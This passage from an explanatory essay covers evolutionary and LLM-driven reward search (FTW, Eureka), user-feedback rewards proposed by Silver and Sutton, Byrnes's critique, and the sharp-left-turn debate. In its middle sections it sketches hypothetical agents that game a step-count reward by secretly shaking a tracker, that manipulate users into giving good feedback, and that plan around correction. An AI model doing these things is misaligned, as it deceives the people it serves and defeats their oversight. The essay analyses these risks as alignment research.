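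In each round, a separate policy was trained on each of 16 candidate rewards. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, with a log of the task score and every part of the reward during training, and wrote 16 new versions. The log helps because a low score alone doesn't show which part of the reward failed. Five independent runs of five rounds each produced 400 candidates per task.

Ma and colleagues call this an evolutionary search, but its mutations can be much larger than those in PBT. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target position. The first reward function included a term that grew as the nearest fingertip moved away from the object, which seems to be a mistake. The revised version made the term grow as the fingertip approached and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. PBT could not have made either change to an FTW table, since it could not reverse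 a sign or add an event.

A program can also make a reward depend on the situation. In the earlier example with ten seconds left, attacking had an expected reward of 0.5a − 0.4b whatever the score, where a was the reward for a red capture and b the penalty for a blue one. A program could keep a at 1 and set b to 10 when red leads and 1 when it trails. Attacking would then be worth −3.5 when red leads and +0.1 when it trails, compared with zero for guarding. The player would therefore have a reason to guard when ahead and attack when behind, and no fixed table could give it both incentives.

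Ma and colleagues tested *Eureka* on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those written by experts on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in another, which is 24 of 29 overall, or 83%. The paper's summary gives 83% as the share of tasks on which *Eureka* outperformed the experts, so that figure seems to include ties. The average improvement was 52% on a normalised scale. If anything, the comparison favoured the experts, because the learning algorithm used settings that other people had tuned for the experts' rewards.

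More recent projects have mainly changed how the search proposes and selects programs. *R²E* (2026) criticises *Eureka* and its successors for drawing every candidate from the language model in the same way, and instead gives parallel copies of the model different roles. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robot navigation from a simple seed program, either by correcting one candidate's weaknesses or by combining two candidates. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also combines pairs of programs, and keeps those whose agents end up closest, by a measured distance, to the behaviour they should imitate.

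The same kind of search can find rewards for training language models. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the language model Kimi K2 wrote ten reward functions in each of five rounds, to train another model to reason. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics card. After each round, the system ranked the candidates by their F1 score, a measure of accuracy, on the test set, which inflates the winner's score on that set. If all 50 candidates were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would still be about 2.2 points above the average. Evaluating the winner fairly would require questions not used in the search.

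### Rewards that adapt to their users

A simulator can compute whether a robot has turned a cup, but there is no such score for much of what people want from an AI assistant. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) suggests using the user's feedback as the outer criterion. David Silver also worked on AlphaStar and on the reward networks of Zheng and colleagues.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action leads to, such as a student's exam results. They think that rewards based on a rater's opinion of an action, before anyone has seen its consequences, prevent an agent from finding strategies that the rater underestimates. Because a general assistant can't pursue one measurement for every user, they propose a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the request. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward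 might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. This is two-tier optimisation with user feedback in place of match results, and the agent keeps learning while people use it.

Silver and Sutton present a reward that can change as a possible safety benefit. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They suggest that signs of human concern could change such an agent's reward long before that happened. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

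Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that Silver and Sutton's plan would fail for a sufficiently capable agent. Byrnes imagines a network that sets 100 coefficients on measurements such as body mass index or company profits, using feedback from a user who presses a "good" or "bad" button. If every setting of the coefficients gives a powerful agent a reason to do harm, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could fasten the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for real exercise could force the user to keep running. Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that the user's feedback could also serve as the agent's overall reward. Byrnes replies that the agent could then get more reward by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving good feedback.

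Byrnes says he may be misreading the proposal, and his reading may be too narrow. Silver and Sutton's network also takes the agent's interactions with the user as input, so it could in principle penalise pressure on the user. Byrnes gives examples, but no proof, for the claim that every available reward is dangerous, and he thinks a suitable reward function probably exists. The disagreement is therefore about whether user feedback would lead the search to that function.

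That depends on whether the user can correct the reward in time. Suppose the reward is the number of steps recorded over ten days, and the user walks 8,000 steps a day. An agent that shakes the tracker at full speed records 50,000 steps on the first day before the user notices and stops it. An agent that shakes it more gently records a believable 15,000 steps every day.

| Agent's plan | Steps recorded in ten days |
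|---|---|
| Encourage the user to walk | 80,000 |
| Shake the tracker fast until the user stops it | 122,000 |
| Shake the tracker gently and hide it | 150,000 |

Silver and Sutton's argument works for the second plan, because the user sees the problem and corrects the reward after a day. The third plan earns the most under the current reward, and a user who trusts the tracker will be at least as satisfied with it as with the first plan. An agent would deliberately choose the third plan only if it could foresee the correction and judged its plans by the current reward. Byrnes accepts that finding and fixing bad behaviour works today and will for a while, but expects it to fail once agents can plan around it.

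An FTW agent could not have deceived the search in this way, because its actions affected only the match and the game computed the result. It could raise its rating only by helping its team win. A user's satisfaction also depends on what the user notices and believes, which makes it a much easier outer criterion to meet by the wrong means.

In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver defends adapting rewards to human distress, but he doesn't claim to have the answers and says that making it safe needs an enormous amount of research. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects failures of this kind to become a serious problem again in future systems, because their reward functions will be written in code rather than ordinary language. *Eureka* only partly changes this, because it turns a description in ordinary language into code, and the agent still learns from that code, including any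 mistakes in it.

### What human evolution adds

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. It gave people drives such as the desire for sex because, when humans were evolving, people with these drives left more descendants. Selection for reproduction thus produced people who pursue other things, and contraception now lets them satisfy their desire for sex without having children. By analogy, an AI selected for good results might acquire drives that produce those results in training but something else later.

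Some writers draw a stronger conclusion, known as the "sharp left turn", that an AI's abilities could suddenly extend to many new areas while the training that made it behave well fails to carry over, much as human abilities outgrew the control of natural selection. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, rejects the example of human evolution, arguing that human drives have served genetic fitness well so far because there are now more than eight billion people. But birth rates in many rich countries are below replacement level, so past population growth doesn't show whether those drives still serve genetic fitness.

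Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans departed from fitness but argues that this is no evidence about AI. Pope explains the sudden rise in human abilities by starting from the fact that almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. At two brain updates a second, a person makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the genes. Once culture could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, human knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than it could have through evolution alone. AI developers don't discard learning on this scale, so Pope sees no similar untapped source of rapid gains for AI.

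According to Pope, a developer would have to meet three conditions to repeat what happened to humans. FTW meets them only in part:

| Condition | Human evolution | FTW |
|---|---|---|
| The inner objective does not mention the outer one | The brain's learning signals don't mention genetic fitness | The reward table doesn't include winning |
| Inner learning vastly exceeds the outer search | About 1.2 billion brain updates per generation | About 1,400 network updates between possible changes of table |
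| The outer search does not intervene in inner learning | No correction within a life | No correction for 1,000 matches, after which PBT may replace the agent |

Even the first match is incomplete, because evolution had no designer to choose the rewarded events and their signs.

The second row differs by a factor of nearly a million, but the ratio may matter less than whether the learning is passed on. Pope doubts that developers would ever use many times more computing for inner learning than for the outer search, because it would be inefficient. PBT did something close to this, since comparing two ratings takes almost no computing and nearly all of it went into playing and learning. This was not wasteful, because an agent that copied another kept everything the other's network had learned. The roughly 625,000 updates behind a finished agent built on one another, so there was no lost learning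 for a later breakthrough to recover.

The other searches resemble evolution in different ways:

| Search | Rewards it can express | When the outer criterion corrects them | What a new learner inherits besides the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | A fixed list of candidates | After a whole life | Nothing |
| FTW | Thirteen weights with fixed signs | After at least 1,000 matches | A trained network |
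| Zheng and colleagues | A network that reads the agent's history | Every five policy updates | Nothing |
| Ma and colleagues | Programs that read the simulator's variables | After a training run | Nothing, though the language model reads a training log |
| Silver and Sutton | A network that reads the user and the world | When the user gives feedback | The same agent continues |
| Human evolution | Whatever drives genes can build into a brain | Once a generation | Inborn abilities and culture |

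The search by Singh and colleagues and the simulated creatures of Ackley and Littman most resemble evolution without culture, because what an individual learned was not passed on. In FTW, a habit that helped an agent win could spread when its network was copied, even if the internal reward table did not reward that habit.

Pope also objects to treating ancestral and modern humans as one system trained in one environment and then used in another. Modern people learn throughout their lives from their own experiences, so they are new learners in a new environment, with roughly the same reward circuitry as their ancestors. The FTW agents that played against people were frozen, so they are a poor model of the human case.

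A better model would keep the agents learning and change the game. Suppose time spent in the map's central room now decides the match, and PBT is off. The agents would keep learning to capture flags because their tables still reward captures, much as people who use contraception still want sex. If PBT were on, it would start to favour networks that spent time in the central room and tables that put less weight on captures. But cutting a weight to a tenth would take at least 9,000 matches, and PBT could never add a reward for being in the room. Evolution has had even fewer rounds to respond to reliable contraception, which has been common for only about three generations.

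In this experiment the agents would learn successfully, but their behaviour would still depart from the outer criterion because their reward would be out of date. Pope agrees that two-level optimisation made the human departure from fitness easy to predict, but argues that AI training mostly lacks this structure. The argument is therefore much less reassuring about systems that have two levels, such as FTW and the one Silver and Sutton propose. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can direct a large amount of autonomous learning, which moves toward Pope's second condition. Unlike a species, their agent would never have to start again from nothing, and the user could correct it at any time.

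Commenters on Pope's post have disagreed about whether newer language models meet the conditions. One suggested that models trained to write very long chains of reasoning before answering come close, because they do much of their work inside each chain. Another replied that training can use the content of the reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The same commenter added that the model keeps what it has learned when a chain ends.

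Byrnes, who expects alignment to be hard, also thinks that evolution is a poor analogy. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) reviews the debate and proposes a different analogy, in which an intelligent designer sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) concludes from this scenario that the danger depends on how closely anyone supervises the learning, rather than on whether learners come in generations. On that view, the number of matches played between corrections matters less than whether the corrections respond to the right things, and PBT checked the FTW agents hundreds of times but only for whether they won.
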